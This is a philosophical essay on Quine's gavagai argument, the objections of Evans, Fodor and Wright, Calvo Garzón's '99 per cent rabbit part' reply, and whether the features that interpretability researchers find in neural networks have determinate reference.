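# Quine's Inscrutability of Reference and the Features of Neural Networks

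## Quine's rabbit argument and what a network feature is

The inscrutability of reference is the thesis in the philosophy of language that no fact settles which things a word refers to, in the sense that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued for it in 1960, using the example of an invented word, "gavagai", which speakers of an unknown language utter when a rabbit is nearby. The word might refer to rabbits, but it might equally refer to parts of rabbits that are still attached to the animal, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, and nothing a speaker says or does would show which.

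Quine's evidence was speakers' behaviour. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, offer a different kind of evidence. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and researchers can record all of those numbers and change any of them, which nobody can do with a speaker's brain. Researchers also describe what they find in terms of reference, saying, for example, that a pattern stands for cats. The complete internal record may settle what the pattern refers to, or Quine's puzzle may arise again for the record itself. Deciding which is true requires the exact form of his argument, because loose versions are easy to refute or confuse with other problems.

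### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned, with no interpreter or related language to help her. Her only evidence is what strikes the speakers' senses and what they then do. Quine called this task radical translation.

A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a guess at the translation. She will not learn much more just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that amount to "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The man says only one of them at a time, so she cannot tell from his remarks that he would have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". She has to put sentences to him and see whether he agrees.

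To do that, the linguist has to recognize the man's words for yes and no, and gestures are an unreliable guide across cultures. In Quine's example the two words are "Evet" and "Yok", and she can use two tests to tell which is which. She can repeat the man's own remarks back to him, and the word he answers with most often is probably yes. Or she can reply to his remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves him calmer. Neither test is conclusive, but if she guesses wrong, she will have trouble throughout her later work and will start again.

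The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in front of a brown rabbit, a white rabbit, and an owl. The speaker's dispositions to answer make up what Quine called the stimulus meaning of the sentence. A stimulation is a pattern of light on the eye over a short span of time, together with whatever reaches the other senses. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one date, if there is some other stimulation *t* such that the speaker would dissent from the sentence after *t* and then assent to it after *s*. Requiring this change of answer excludes stimulations that have no bearing on it. For example, a man who believes that someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent to that sentence all day, whatever he sees. The negative stimulus meaning is defined in the same way, with assent and dissent exchanged. The stimulus meaning is the pair of these two classes,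 and two sentences are stimulus-synonymous when their pairs coincide.

The definition concerns stimulations and leaves rabbits out because a good counterfeit rabbit would prompt the same yes.

Some sentences suit this method better than others. Quine imagined a local fly that stays near rabbits. A man who knows about the fly will say yes to a blurred movement in the grass when he sees one hovering there, while the linguist, who doesn't know about it, will say no. The stimulus meaning therefore depends partly on background knowledge. Such knowledge has very little effect on the stimulus meaning of "Red", but it determines almost all of that of "Bachelor", since assent depends on what the speaker happens to know about the man in view. Quine used the term "observation sentences" for those whose stimulus meanings vary little from speaker to speaker, and the linguist starts with them.

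Quine later became unhappy with the step of matching stimulus meanings between speakers. Two people share no nerve endings, so it is unclear in what sense they undergo the same stimulation. In the revised edition of *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), he gave up the matching and settled for fluent conversation between the speakers. Networks don't have this difficulty, because two of them can receive the same photograph, pixel for pixel.

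### From sentences to words

Up to this point the linguist is doing ordinary science. Her translation of "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, as "There's a rabbit" is either right or wrong. The trouble begins when she tries to work out what the word "gavagai" refers to.

She cannot translate a language one sentence at a time, because there is no end to its sentences and most of them answer to nothing currently in view. She has to cut them into short recurring pieces, list the pieces as words, and pair these with English words and constructions. Quine called the pairings analytical hypotheses. When "gavagai" turns up as a piece of some longer sentence, she will want to put "rabbit" beside it. But her evidence was evidence about the sentence, and it fits several accounts of what the word refers to:

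- rabbits, whole and lasting as long as rabbits last;
- undetached rabbit parts, all of them, from ears to livers;
- stages of rabbits, each a brief slice of a rabbit's history;
- the fusion of all rabbits, which is one scattered object made up of all the rabbits there are;
- rabbithood, an abstract universal that shows itself wherever there is a rabbit.

The five translations of "gavagai" refer to very different things. One rabbit that sits still for a minute is a single animal, a great many undetached parts and any number of stages. If "gavagai" names the fusion of all rabbits or the universal rabbithood, it does not divide the world into countable items at all. Yet a rabbit is in view on exactly the same occasions as an undetached rabbit part, a rabbit stage, a piece of the fusion or an instance of rabbithood. All five translations therefore give the whole sentence "Gavagai" the same stimulus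 meaning.

Pointing doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to, because someone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts, its present stage, a portion of the fusion of all rabbits, and a place where rabbithood is instantiated. The same is true of every new gesture, whether the linguist points at the foot instead of the ear or tries again an hour later.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how the translator might try to settle the question by asking. She points to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot and asks, in the man's language, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" He answers "Evet". Since the ear and the foot are different parts, "gavagai" seems to refer to the whole animal. But to ask the question, she had to use some expression in his language for "is the same as". If that expression actually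 means "is part of the same rabbit as", then "Evet" is the correct answer even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. A second translator can therefore accept every answer the first one gets and still translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part".

Asking for a count does not settle the translation either. Suppose two rabbits are on the grass and the linguist asks how many gavagai there are. The man answers with a word she translates as "two". Her rival, who takes "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts, translates the word in this construction as "parts of two animals", and the answer is just as true. For rabbit stages, he would use "stages of two animals". A language distinguishes and counts things using plurals, numerals, articles, and the words "same" and "other", which together form its apparatus of individuation. If the linguist already had a translation of the man's apparatus, her questions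 would settle the matter within minutes. But she can translate it only through analytical hypotheses, which she can adjust along with her hypothesis about "gavagai".

A speaker's assent and dissent determine the meanings of some words better than others. His word for "not" turns a sentence he accepts into one he rejects, and his word for "and" forms compounds he accepts exactly when he accepts both halves, so assent and dissent are enough to identify these words. But the truth of "All rabbits are timid" depends on which objects its words are true of, and stimulus meaning does not determine those objects.

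Critics have long suspected that the compensating adjustments cannot be sustained across a whole language. Gareth Evans developed the best-known version of this objection, using examples of how words combine. Quine accepted that a working linguist will translate the word as "rabbit", reasoning that people tend to have short words for conspicuous whole things. He considered this a sensible practical rule, but not a law about speech.

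The sensible rule has some mathematical support. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) models a learner who faces infinitely many candidate meanings each time a word occurs, and shows that the learner can succeed by ranking the candidates by plausibility, even if the ranking is quite weak. This partly explains how a child arrives at "rabbit". It doesn't answer Quine's claim, as the paper more or less recognises, because it interprets him as chiefly concerned with candidates that apply to exactly the same stimuli and are therefore indistinguishable in principle. The learner could use a ranking to choose among those candidates even if there were no fact about which one was correct.

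### Two theses, and the claim that there is no fact

Quine held a second thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, which is often called by the same name. Inscrutability of reference is about words and does not affect the truth of whole sentences. If "There's a rabbit" is true, so is "There's an undetached rabbit part". Indeterminacy of translation, which is about whole sentences, holds that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate one native sentence into English sentences that are not equivalent in any plausible sense and might even differ in truth value.

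Quine also argued for the two theses differently, using what he came to call the argument from below and the argument from above. The argument from below is the rabbit argument. The argument from above starts from scientific theory. Two theories can agree on every observation sentence and disagree about what lies behind the observations. Call the theories A and B, and suppose that two translators both believe A. They match a foreign physicist's observation sentences with their own. One then translates his remaining sentences so that he comes out believing A. The other, with more trouble, translates them so that he comes out believing B. Both translation manuals fit his speech, and a sentence such as "Neutrinos lack mass" may correspond to nothing in particular in his language. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that this argument either assumes the conclusion of the argument from below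 or fails to reach its own. A pattern inside a network that supposedly stands for cats is a candidate for reference, so the rabbit argument bears on it first. Indeterminacy of translation becomes pressing when someone tries to infer whole beliefs from a system.

Both theses deny that there is a fact to be found, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find it. There was an exact number of rabbits in Kent on the first of May 1500, even though nobody will ever know it. Quine thought reference was different, because the man's word has no hidden referent that a cleverer linguist might discover. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to his physicalism, on which either the physical facts fix what a word refers to or there is no such fact. If all the physical facts fit rabbits and rabbit parts equally well, no further fact makes one translator right and another wrong.

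Many philosophers have found this impossible to accept about their own words. If reference is inscrutable for the speaker of an unfamiliar language, it is also inscrutable for an English speaker who says "rabbit". Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock have each objected that people know what they mean by their own words in a way that outsiders do not. This objection is strong for humans but much weaker for a network that sorts photographs, because hardly anyone supposes that the network has private authority over what its numbers stand for.

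### Evidence from inside the head

The rabbit story leaves out what is in the man's brain, and Quine's conclusion may depend on that omission. His remarks over some thirty years support different answers on whether it does.

In 1960 Quine wrote that it would be inappropriate to look deep into the speaker's head even if it were feasible, because he was after the usage that a society instils in its members, and each member's nerves may carry it differently. In *Pursuit of Truth* he said more bluntly that a psychologist may choose whether to be a behaviourist but a linguist has no choice, since everyone learns language by observing other people's speech and having their own corrected. He compared speakers to bushes clipped to the same outward shape whose twigs grow differently inside, and to "dissimilar machines similarly programmed". On this account, a brain scan can show how one person carries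 the language, but this adds nothing to what his words mean.

Elsewhere Quine treated behavioural explanation as a stopgap. In 1975 he distinguished mental, behavioural and physiological levels of explanation, and recommended the behavioural level until physiology could replace it. In 1979 he wrote that neurology explains mental states, to the extent that anything does, and that behaviour only lets investigators specify them objectively. So he had no objection in principle to neural evidence, but he doubted that it would help. In 1970 he said that one cannot expect to find "a distinctive mechanism for every purported distinction" that people can draw in mentalistic language. In 1960 he considered a bilingual whose two words for rabbits lead to the same neural state. He replied that this shows that the bilingual has a private translation manual in his nerves, and that another bilingual could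 have an incompatible one without speaking either language any differently.

Quine's argument from language learning does not transfer well to networks, because nobody learned a pattern of numbers inside a network by having its use corrected in public, and a researcher who asks about the pattern is asking only about that network. His doubt about mechanisms does transfer. It was an expectation about what physiology would find, which nobody could check in 1970, but researchers can check the equivalent expectation for a trained network.

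The most relevant objection came from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who pointed out in 1968 that every theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists can always devise another theory that fits the same data, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables or trees. Chomsky saw no reason to treat meaning differently. If translation manuals also go beyond the data, linguists face the ordinary uncertainty of science and should keep looking for more evidence.

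Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the distinction between physics and translation. The uncertainty of physics disappears once we accept a physical theory, because within that theory there simply are electrons. He claimed that translation stays open even then, because both manuals would still fit the whole truth about nature according to that theory.

Quine's reply is clear, but it depends heavily on what counts as part of the whole truth about nature. If the relevant facts are the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent, the rabbit example already shows that they fit several translation manuals. If neurology also counts, the example doesn't show this, because it includes nothing about the speaker's nerves. The reply then depends on Quine's prediction that nothing in the nerves distinguishes rabbits from rabbit parts. One can accept that prediction and still admit that it needs support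 case by case.

### What researchers find inside a network

Engineers can train an image network to name the animal in a photograph. The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and passes on a result, the next layer does the same with those results, and so on until the last layer gives a score for each animal. The numbers the units produce for a given photograph are called activations. If a middle layer has a thousand units, its activations form a list of a thousand numbers, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

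A feature is a unit, a direction in that space or some other pattern that researchers treat as standing for something. Suppose our network's activations lie far out along one direction when the photograph shows a cat and near zero when it does not. Researchers would call that direction a cat feature. Early work on image networks looked for features in single units, such as one for red and another for vertical edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on the field that tries to explain how trained networks work internally, reports that this view came into doubt as networks grew. Many researchers now think that networks hold features in superposition, with each feature spread over many units and each unit involved in many features.

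One way to find the cat feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The researcher collects photographs with and without cats, records the activations *a* for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for the photographs with cats and negative for the rest. If the probe works on new photographs, the activations carry information about cats, but the network may not use that information.

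A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum

*a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ*

where the *d*'s are directions that it learns once and for all, and the *f*'s are amounts that it computes afresh for each photograph. There are usually many more directions than units, perhaps sixteen thousand for our thousand, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so that for any one photograph most of the amounts are zero. Each direction is a candidate feature. The researcher then looks at the photographs for which a given amount is largest, sees that they are all of cats, and writes "cat" beside it.

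Like the linguist who heard "gavagai", she has a signal that comes and goes depending on what is in view, and she has chosen the English word for it herself.

Unlike the linguist, she can intervene inside the system she is studying. An intervention deliberately changes an activation to see what changes downstream. She might add a multiple of the cat direction to the middle-layer activations for a photograph of a dog and find that the final score for "cat" goes up. Or she might remove the direction from the activations for a photograph of a cat and find that the score drops. Results like these indicate that the network uses the direction, which she could not learn from the probe alone.

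Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature", and their definitions differ in ways that matter for a question about reference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* starts from a correspondence between some aspect of a network's internals and an outside condition that the network uses in its task, so its notion of a feature includes a relation to the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, calls the notion "central yet elusive" and defines features as the basic units of representation, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. Researchers could in principle apply that test without settling what any of the units refers to. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats features as unseen entities that researchers must posit, much as physicists posited subatomic particles, even though every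 number in the network can be inspected.

The comparison with particles suggests that full access to a network does not mean full access to its features, because features are posited by a theory about the network's recorded numbers. But this alone does not make features indeterminate in the way Quine thought the reference of "gavagai" was. He thought electrons were posits too, and still held that there were facts about them. The cat direction may be as real as an electron even if it remains open what the direction stands for.

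Philosophers call the physical state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Here the vehicle is the direction in the middle layer, and the content is cats, if the label is right. Researchers record and intervene on vehicles, and they infer contents partly from those experiments. Quine's question is about the contents.

Whether a feature is active in a model's computation and what it refers to are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that language models have reference in a machine-specific sense, and relies heavily on intervention. Its main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper emphasises that nobody supplied this feature to the model as a ready-made human concept, and that it is active in the model's computation. This is a good argument against the view that the model has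 merely memorised strings of characters. But someone who accepts all of it can still ask whether the feature refers to the bridge, to undetached parts of the bridge or to stages of it, since all three are compatible with the same role in the computation.

It is also doubtful whether a single feature refers to objects at all. Quine capitalized "Gavagai" when he meant the sentence and wrote it in lowercase when he meant the word. The sentence reports that a rabbit is there, and it could do so in a language with no word for rabbits, just as "It's raining" reports rain without naming an object that rains. A cat feature that is high when a cat is in view and low otherwise behaves like the sentence. Treating it as a word that is true of each individual cat assumes that the network has something like the apparatus of individuation, which includes devices such as plurals, and a direction in a middle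 layer does not supply that apparatus.

### Foxes at dusk

A more familiar problem, which philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem, resembles Quine's but is different. Suppose that a network's cat feature is high for cats and occasionally for a fox photographed at dusk. One can say that the feature stands for cats and the network is wrong about some foxes, or that it stands for cats-or-foxes-at-dusk and the network made no mistake. The problem is hard because the activations are the same on either account, so something else has to determine which of them count as errors, perhaps the training labels or how the rest of the network uses the signal.

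Still, a photograph of a fox at dusk fits only one of the two readings, and the researcher can find such a photograph, run the network on it and argue about the result.

Sometimes a simple test can distinguish between rival interpretations of a label. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), an essay on language games and machine learning, mistakenly attributes the inscrutability of reference to an image classifier whose label "wolf" turned out to designate snow. A photograph of a wolf on grass, or of a husky in a snowfield, would expose the difference. The essay's list of rivals for "gavagai" has the same weakness. It includes the rabbit's ears, its whiskers and the animal in one particular position. The linguist can test for a position by waiting until the rabbit moves, and for ears by hiding them and asking again. Quine's rival was undetached rabbit parts of every kind, so any part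 still visible would fit it.

The corresponding rival interpretations of the cat feature are that it represents cats, undetached cat parts or stages of cats. If a photograph shows a cat's tail sticking out from behind a sofa, it shows an undetached cat part, and there is a cat behind the sofa. If the tail has been detached, there is no cat and no undetached cat part. Testing the feature on another ten million photographs could show whether it also responds to foxes or snow, but it could not distinguish cats from undetached cat parts, because every photograph that shows a cat also shows undetached parts of one.

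## Evans's white-legged rabbit and the 99 per cent rabbit part

Speakers combine "gavagai" with other words, and a combination can be true of a part of a rabbit without being true of the rabbit. Gareth Evans based two tests on this in "Identity and Predication" (1975). He used only the evidence Quine allowed, which was what speakers assent to and dissent from. He also avoided relying on the apparatus of individuation, which Quine's translators can always adjust.

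### White gavagai

Suppose the linguist has found a word that seems to mean "white", and speakers say yes to "White gavagai?" in front of a white rabbit. She then shows them a brown rabbit with one white leg, and they say no. She should expect this if "gavagai" refers to rabbits, because the phrase is then true only of things that are white and rabbits, and this rabbit is brown. Her rival takes "gavagai" to refer to undetached rabbit parts, so he has to say that the phrase is true of anything that is both white and an undetached rabbit part. The leg is both, so he should expect them to say yes.

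Quine thought that people learn "white rabbit" much as they learn "rabbit", by noticing when others agree to it, and that the phrase requires white and rabbit to overlap in the scene. Evans answered that overlap is not enough. If several brown rabbits huddle so that their white tails form one continuous patch, white and rabbit overlap over a large area, but speakers still say no to "white rabbit". They say yes only when the white spreads over a single animal in the right way. So the use of "white rabbit" depends on the boundaries of whole rabbits, even when no one is counting them.

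The rival can try changing what "white" is true of. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out Evans's case against this as a choice between three bad options:

- If "white" is true of white things, the leg of the brown rabbit is a white gavagai.
- If "white" is true of parts of white rabbits, the leg no longer qualifies, but neither does a white house.
- If "white" is true of parts of white things, the house is fine, but the leg is itself a white thing. Any part of the leg is then a white gavagai.

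Christopher Hookway suggested in 1988 that the rival could let the meaning of "white" depend on the word beside it. Next to "gavagai" it means "part of a white rabbit", and everywhere else it means "white". This gives the right answer for the brown rabbit and the house.

Hookway offered the idea as a first approximation, and it quickly gets complicated. If "cat" and "house" are to refer to parts as well, "white" and every other colour word need a new clause for each of those nouns. Numerals have the same problem. The rival translated "two" as "parts of two animals" when the subject was rabbits, but that translation doesn't work for two roses, which are not animals, or two stones, which are neither animals nor plants. The rival could leave the other nouns alone and apply the strange translation only to "gavagai". That would be consistent, though it is hard to see why a language would treat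 rabbits so differently from roses.

### Partly red, partly green gavagai

In Evans's second test, the rival can translate "partly red" on its own but not together with "partly green". A rabbit is partly red exactly when it has a red part, so the rival can translate "partly red gavagai" as "red rabbit part" and fit speakers' answers. But speakers also agree that a rabbit with a red front and a green back is a partly red, partly green gavagai. The rival's translation would require a rabbit part that is red all over and green all over, and there is no such part.

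Hookway's method can deal with this too. Next to "gavagai", "partly red" could mean "part of a partly red rabbit". But speakers can also call a bottle partly empty, so "partly" is a separate word, and the rival interpretation needs a rule for it. A full rule needs four clauses: one for "partly red gavagai", one for when another colour word comes between "red" and "gavagai", one for when another "partly" phrase does, and one for everything else. The rule gives the right answers, but it is odd to attribute it to a speaker.

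The rival can also make a much simpler reply and keep the ordinary meaning of "partly". The red and green rabbit has many undetached parts that include some of each colour, such as the whole animal except one ear. These parts are partly red and partly green, and only a rabbit that is partly red and partly green can have them. The white-legged rabbit is a better test, because this one rules out translating "partly red" as "red" but doesn't rule out the rival's translation of "gavagai".

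In 1993 Jerry Fodor proposed another good example, the sentence "Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear." If "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts and "ear" to undetached ear parts, the sentence is false, because the tip of a rabbit's ear is both. Williams tried to answer this by letting what "rabbit" applies to depend on which whole is under discussion, so that the tip counts as a rabbit when people are talking about rabbits and as an ear when they are talking about ears. But people can change the subject halfway through a sentence. On Williams's proposal, someone could tug the ear of a mostly black rabbit, call it a white ear and a mostly black rabbit in the same sentence, and be plainly right. Williams concedes that most of us would hear this as a pun, and he regards Fodor's sentence as a serious problem for the view that "rabbit" refers to rabbit parts.

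### Leaving out one per cent

The white leg and the tip of the ear cause trouble because they are small. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón therefore proposed that "gavagai" refers only to very large parts. His theory has these rules, in plain words:

- "Gavagai" is true of a thing if the thing is an undetached part that makes up 99 per cent of a rabbit, including 99 per cent of its surface.
- "White", followed by a noun, is true of a thing if the thing is white and the noun is true of it.
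- "Partly", followed by a colour word and a noun, is true of a thing if some undetached part of it has that colour and the noun is true of it.

A thing counts as white if enough of its surface is white, and Calvo Garzón used 99 per cent as his example.

The brown rabbit's white leg is far too small to be a gavagai under these rules, and the rabbit's 99 per cent parts are all mostly brown, so none of them is a white gavagai. If "gavagai" instead referred to parts that make up 5 per cent of a rabbit, a brown rabbit with a white patch of that size would include a white gavagai, and Evans's objection would apply again.

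The red and green rabbit is no problem for the theory either, because it has 99 per cent parts that include both colours. Even if only 1 per cent of the rabbit is green, and one of these parts leaves out all of the green, others include some of it. The theory also avoids Fodor's objection, since no part of an ear makes up 99 per cent of a rabbit.

Unlike Hookway's repair, the theory gives "white" one rule that works for rabbits, houses and paper. The other nouns can change reference in the same way, so that "house" refers to 99 per cent house parts.

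### Counting parts that overlap

Each rabbit has infinitely many 99 per cent parts, because there are infinitely many ways to choose the 1 per cent to leave out. If "two gavagai" required two different 99 per cent parts and no third, it would never be true. The rival has to adjust the apparatus of individuation again, but only by translating the speakers' word for "different" as "not overlapping", where two things overlap if they share any part.

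Any two 99 per cent parts of the same rabbit overlap. Each leaves out 1 per cent of the rabbit, so together they leave out at most 2 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of the rabbit belongs to both. Under the new translation, they are therefore not different. Parts of separate rabbits have nothing in common, so the new translation counts them as different.

The rival can now translate "There are exactly two gavagai" as "There are 99 per cent rabbit parts *A* and *B* that do not overlap, and every 99 per cent rabbit part overlaps *A* or *B*." This translation is true only when there are two rabbits. If there is one rabbit, all its 99 per cent parts overlap, so no suitable *A* and *B* exist. If there are three, then for any choice of non-overlapping *A* and *B*, the 99 per cent parts of a third rabbit overlap neither.

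Overlap works here because, among 99 per cent rabbit parts, it behaves as identity does: everything overlaps itself, if *A* overlaps *B* then *B* overlaps *A*, and if *A* overlaps *B* and *B* overlaps *C* then *A* overlaps *C*. The last of these fails for parts in general. A rabbit's front half overlaps its middle, and its middle overlaps its back half, but the two halves don't overlap. For counting, any size above half would do, since two parts that each make up more than half of the same rabbit must overlap.

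The same translation of "different" gives wrong answers for things that can share parts. Suppose two equally long roads run together for a tenth of their length. Any 99 per cent part of either road includes at least nine-tenths of the shared stretch, so any such part of one road overlaps any such part of the other. The rival would have to count one road where speakers count two. He could fix this by counting two parts as the same only when they share at least 98 per cent of the whole.

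Substitutes for identity have a similar weakness when "rabbit" refers to brief stages. The rival then counts two stages as the same when they belong to one continuing rabbit. Williams considers a rabbit called Mopsy that splits in two like an amoeba. A stage from before the split is linked to the later stages of both rabbits, but the later stages of the two rabbits are not linked to each other. "There are at least two rabbits" is then true, because two of the stages are not linked. "There is exactly one rabbit" can also be true, if it means that there is some stage to which all the others are linked. With real identity, the two sentences could never both be true. But rabbits do not split this way, so the case would cause the linguist's rival little trouble in the field.

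### A rabbit that is 98.5 per cent white

Calvo Garzón claimed that observation could never distinguish rabbits from their 99 per cent parts. He argued that "white gavagai" could give the wrong answer only if a brown rabbit had a white part covering 99 per cent of its surface, but a rabbit like that is white. The argument assumes that the part is white all over. But if a rabbit needs only 99 per cent of its surface to be white, a part should also need only 99 per cent.

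Suppose a thing counts as white only if at least 99 per cent of its surface is white. A rabbit with 98.5 per cent of its surface white is then not white. But consider the 99 per cent part that leaves out 1 per cent of the rabbit's surface, all of it non-white. The white area is still 98.5, out of a total of 99, so the part is about 99.5 per cent white and counts as a white gavagai. Under the rival translation, speakers should therefore say yes to "White gavagai?", whereas the linguist expects a no. The same happens for any rabbit that is at least 98.01 per cent white (99 per cent of 99 per cent) but less than 99 per cent.

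Another 99 per cent part of this rabbit leaves out a white 1 per cent of the surface. Its white area is 97.5 out of 99, or about 98.5 per cent, so it isn't white. On the overlap translation, the two parts are the same gavagai because they overlap, so the rival makes "This gavagai is white and the same gavagai is not white" true.

One reasonable but limited reply is that "white" is vague. Nobody measures fur before calling a rabbit white, and nobody could see a difference of one percentage point. The linguist also can only infer the cut-off from speakers' answers. If they seem to call a rabbit white once 95 per cent of it is white, the rival can say that the cut-off for a 99 per cent part is 95 divided by 0.99, or about 96 per cent. He and the linguist will then agree, for any rabbit, about whether there is a white gavagai in front of them.

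However, the new cut-off does not fix "There is a gavagai that is not white". A rabbit that is 95.5 per cent white passes the linguist's test, but its least white 99 per cent part is also about 95.5 per cent white, which is below the rival's cut-off. Vagueness could perhaps hide a difference that small, but it can't hide the difference for phrases that leave less room for judgement. Suppose speakers have a phrase for "entirely white" and the linguist uses it to ask about a white rabbit with one black spot. They say no, but the part that leaves out the spot is entirely white. Or suppose she asks, in front of an ordinary rabbit, whether there is a gavagai without a tail. If the tail is less than 1 per cent of the animal, the rabbit has a 99 per cent part that leaves it out, so speakers should say yes if the rival is right.

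The rival's other option is to reinterpret "white". Williams does this for the smallest rabbit parts by making the word true of a part when that part and the other parts of the same whole together have a white outer surface. In Calvo Garzón's theory, a 99 per cent part would then be white when the thing it is 99 per cent of is white. "Entirely white" and "without a tail" can be reinterpreted the same way. All the 99 per cent parts of a rabbit then get the same description, so the contradiction about the same gavagai disappears and the rival agrees with the linguist in every case above.

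This repair works, but it gives up some of what made the theory attractive. "White" no longer just means white. The rule also has to specify which wholes count, because a 99 per cent rabbit part is also 99 per cent of an object made of that part and a little of the surrounding air. Every description of a part now depends on the whole rabbit, so the theory may not need the parts at all. A follower of Quine would answer that the linguist's only evidence is what speakers say, which still doesn't favour rabbits over rabbit parts.

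A causal theory of reference, on which words refer to whatever causes people to use them, does not exclude even a theory this contrived without further argument. As Williams points out, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are in the same place as the rabbit, and they too are involved in causing the speaker to say "gavagai". The causal objection does apply to some other arguments for inscrutability, which allow "London" to refer to practically anything, including a distant star that has nothing to do with how anyone uses the word. Williams thinks rabbit stages are a stronger rival than rabbit parts, because stages give odd results only in far-fetched cases like Mopsy's.

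### The mirror constraint

Evans developed a different causal requirement in 1981. A theory of meaning contains rules for individual words and derives the meaning of each sentence from them. Evans wanted these derivations to match the causal structure of the speaker's competence. If the theory has a single rule for "white", the speaker should have a single state that helps explain how they respond to every sentence containing that word. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes these states as physical and presumably neurophysiological. Philosophers call this requirement the mirror constraint. In the debate over Evans's tests, it is the first demand for evidence from inside the speaker.

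Evans explained the idea with a tiny language that has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences, one of which might mean that John is bald. A theory of the language could have a hundred rules, one for each sentence, or it could have twenty-one, with ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so we can't choose between them by observing which whole sentences speakers agree or disagree with.

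The effects of a stroke might show which theory is right. If a speaker stops understanding "John is bald" but still understands the other ninety-nine sentences, the theory with a hundred rules looks right. If she stops understanding every sentence about John, or every sentence about baldness, she probably has a separate state for each word. The way people learn a language can provide similar evidence. But Evans thought the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of how the speaker understands sentences, presumably in terms of her nervous system.

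The mirror constraint is a problem for Hookway's repair, which has one clause for "white" next to "gavagai" and another for "white" everywhere else. A speaker who fits the repair should have a separate state for each clause, so she might lose the ability to describe paper as white and still talk about white rabbits. If she learns the word from paper and clouds and immediately applies it correctly to rabbits, or if a neuroscientist finds one state behind all her uses of it, that is evidence against the repair.

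Hookway replied that a follower of Quine can ignore psychological explanations unless they refer to physical mechanisms. This reply is weak against Evans, because he was asking for a physical mechanism, and Quine had no objection in principle to neural evidence. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the constraint after discussing three objections that Wright raised to Evans's account and the replies of Martin Davies, who developed the constraint. Wright later argued against the rival translations by appealing to psychological simplicity rather than the constraint.

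A Quinean can also accept the mirror constraint and deny that it helps. In Calvo Garzón's theory, "gavagai" has one rule and "white" has one rule, and the two combine just as they do in the linguist's theory. If a speaker has one state for each word, both theories fit. If a stroke destroys the state for "white", both predict that she will lose the same sentences. The theories disagree about whether the state for "gavagai" stands for rabbits or for 99 per cent rabbit parts, and the mirror constraint can't settle this because it tests only claims about vehicles, not claims about their contents. Interventions on a network's activations resemble the stroke test and have the same limitation.

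This reply needs a version of the theory that agrees with what speakers say, and the original version does not. The version that reinterprets "white" agrees in the cases above, but its rule for the word is longer because it mentions both a part and the whole it belongs to. Evans might argue that the speaker should therefore go through an extra step, first picking out the part and then finding the whole. The rival has no reason to accept this, because on both his account and the linguist's, the speaker looks at the colour of the whole rabbit before she answers. He uses more words to describe her state, but he can do so without claiming that anything more happens inside her.

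## Elman's word-prediction network and the concept of a rabbit

In 1997 Crispin Wright argued that the linguist's account of what "gavagai" refers to is correct because it credits speakers with simpler thoughts than her rival's account does. The linguist needs only the concept of a rabbit to say what the word refers to. Her rival needs more words to describe the same speaker, and he needs the concepts of a part, of being attached and of 99 per cent as well as that of a rabbit.

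In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (2000), Calvo Garzón used an artificial neural network to answer Wright's objection. He argued that the objection depends on a particular theory of how the brain stores concepts, and that a network which predicts the next word in a sentence stores them differently. He had worked out this answer at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis and the Elimination of the Mental* (1999).

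### Which concept comes first

Wright assumed that a theory of meaning should describe words using concepts that the speakers have. If the rule for "gavagai" mentions rabbits, the speakers should have the concept of a rabbit and use it when they use the word. Wright's question was about which concepts go into the single rule for "gavagai", unlike Evans's mirror constraint, which was about how the rules for words combine.

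Wright claimed that nobody can have the concept of an undetached rabbit part without the concept of the whole animal, or the concept of a rabbit stage without the concept of a rabbit that lasts over time. The dependence seems to run only one way, since a child can think about rabbits without thinking about their undetached parts. Wright's last premise was that we should credit speakers only with the concepts we need to explain how they use their language. He admitted to Calvo Garzón that it was unclear whether this rule, as he had stated it, was strong enough. Calvo Garzón attacked the claim about dependence instead of the rule.

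Before doing so, he pointed out that the objection can't be about all the concepts a speaker has. English speakers can talk about 99 per cent rabbit parts as well as rabbits, so they have both concepts whatever "rabbit" refers to. A perverse translator who interprets "rabbit" as "99 per cent rabbit part" has to interpret the English phrase "99 per cent rabbit part" as "99 per cent part of a 99 per cent rabbit part", and can treat any further phrases of this kind in the same way. The speaker has the same total stock of concepts under both translations, so Wright can only be comparing the concepts that a speaker needs for the single word "rabbit".

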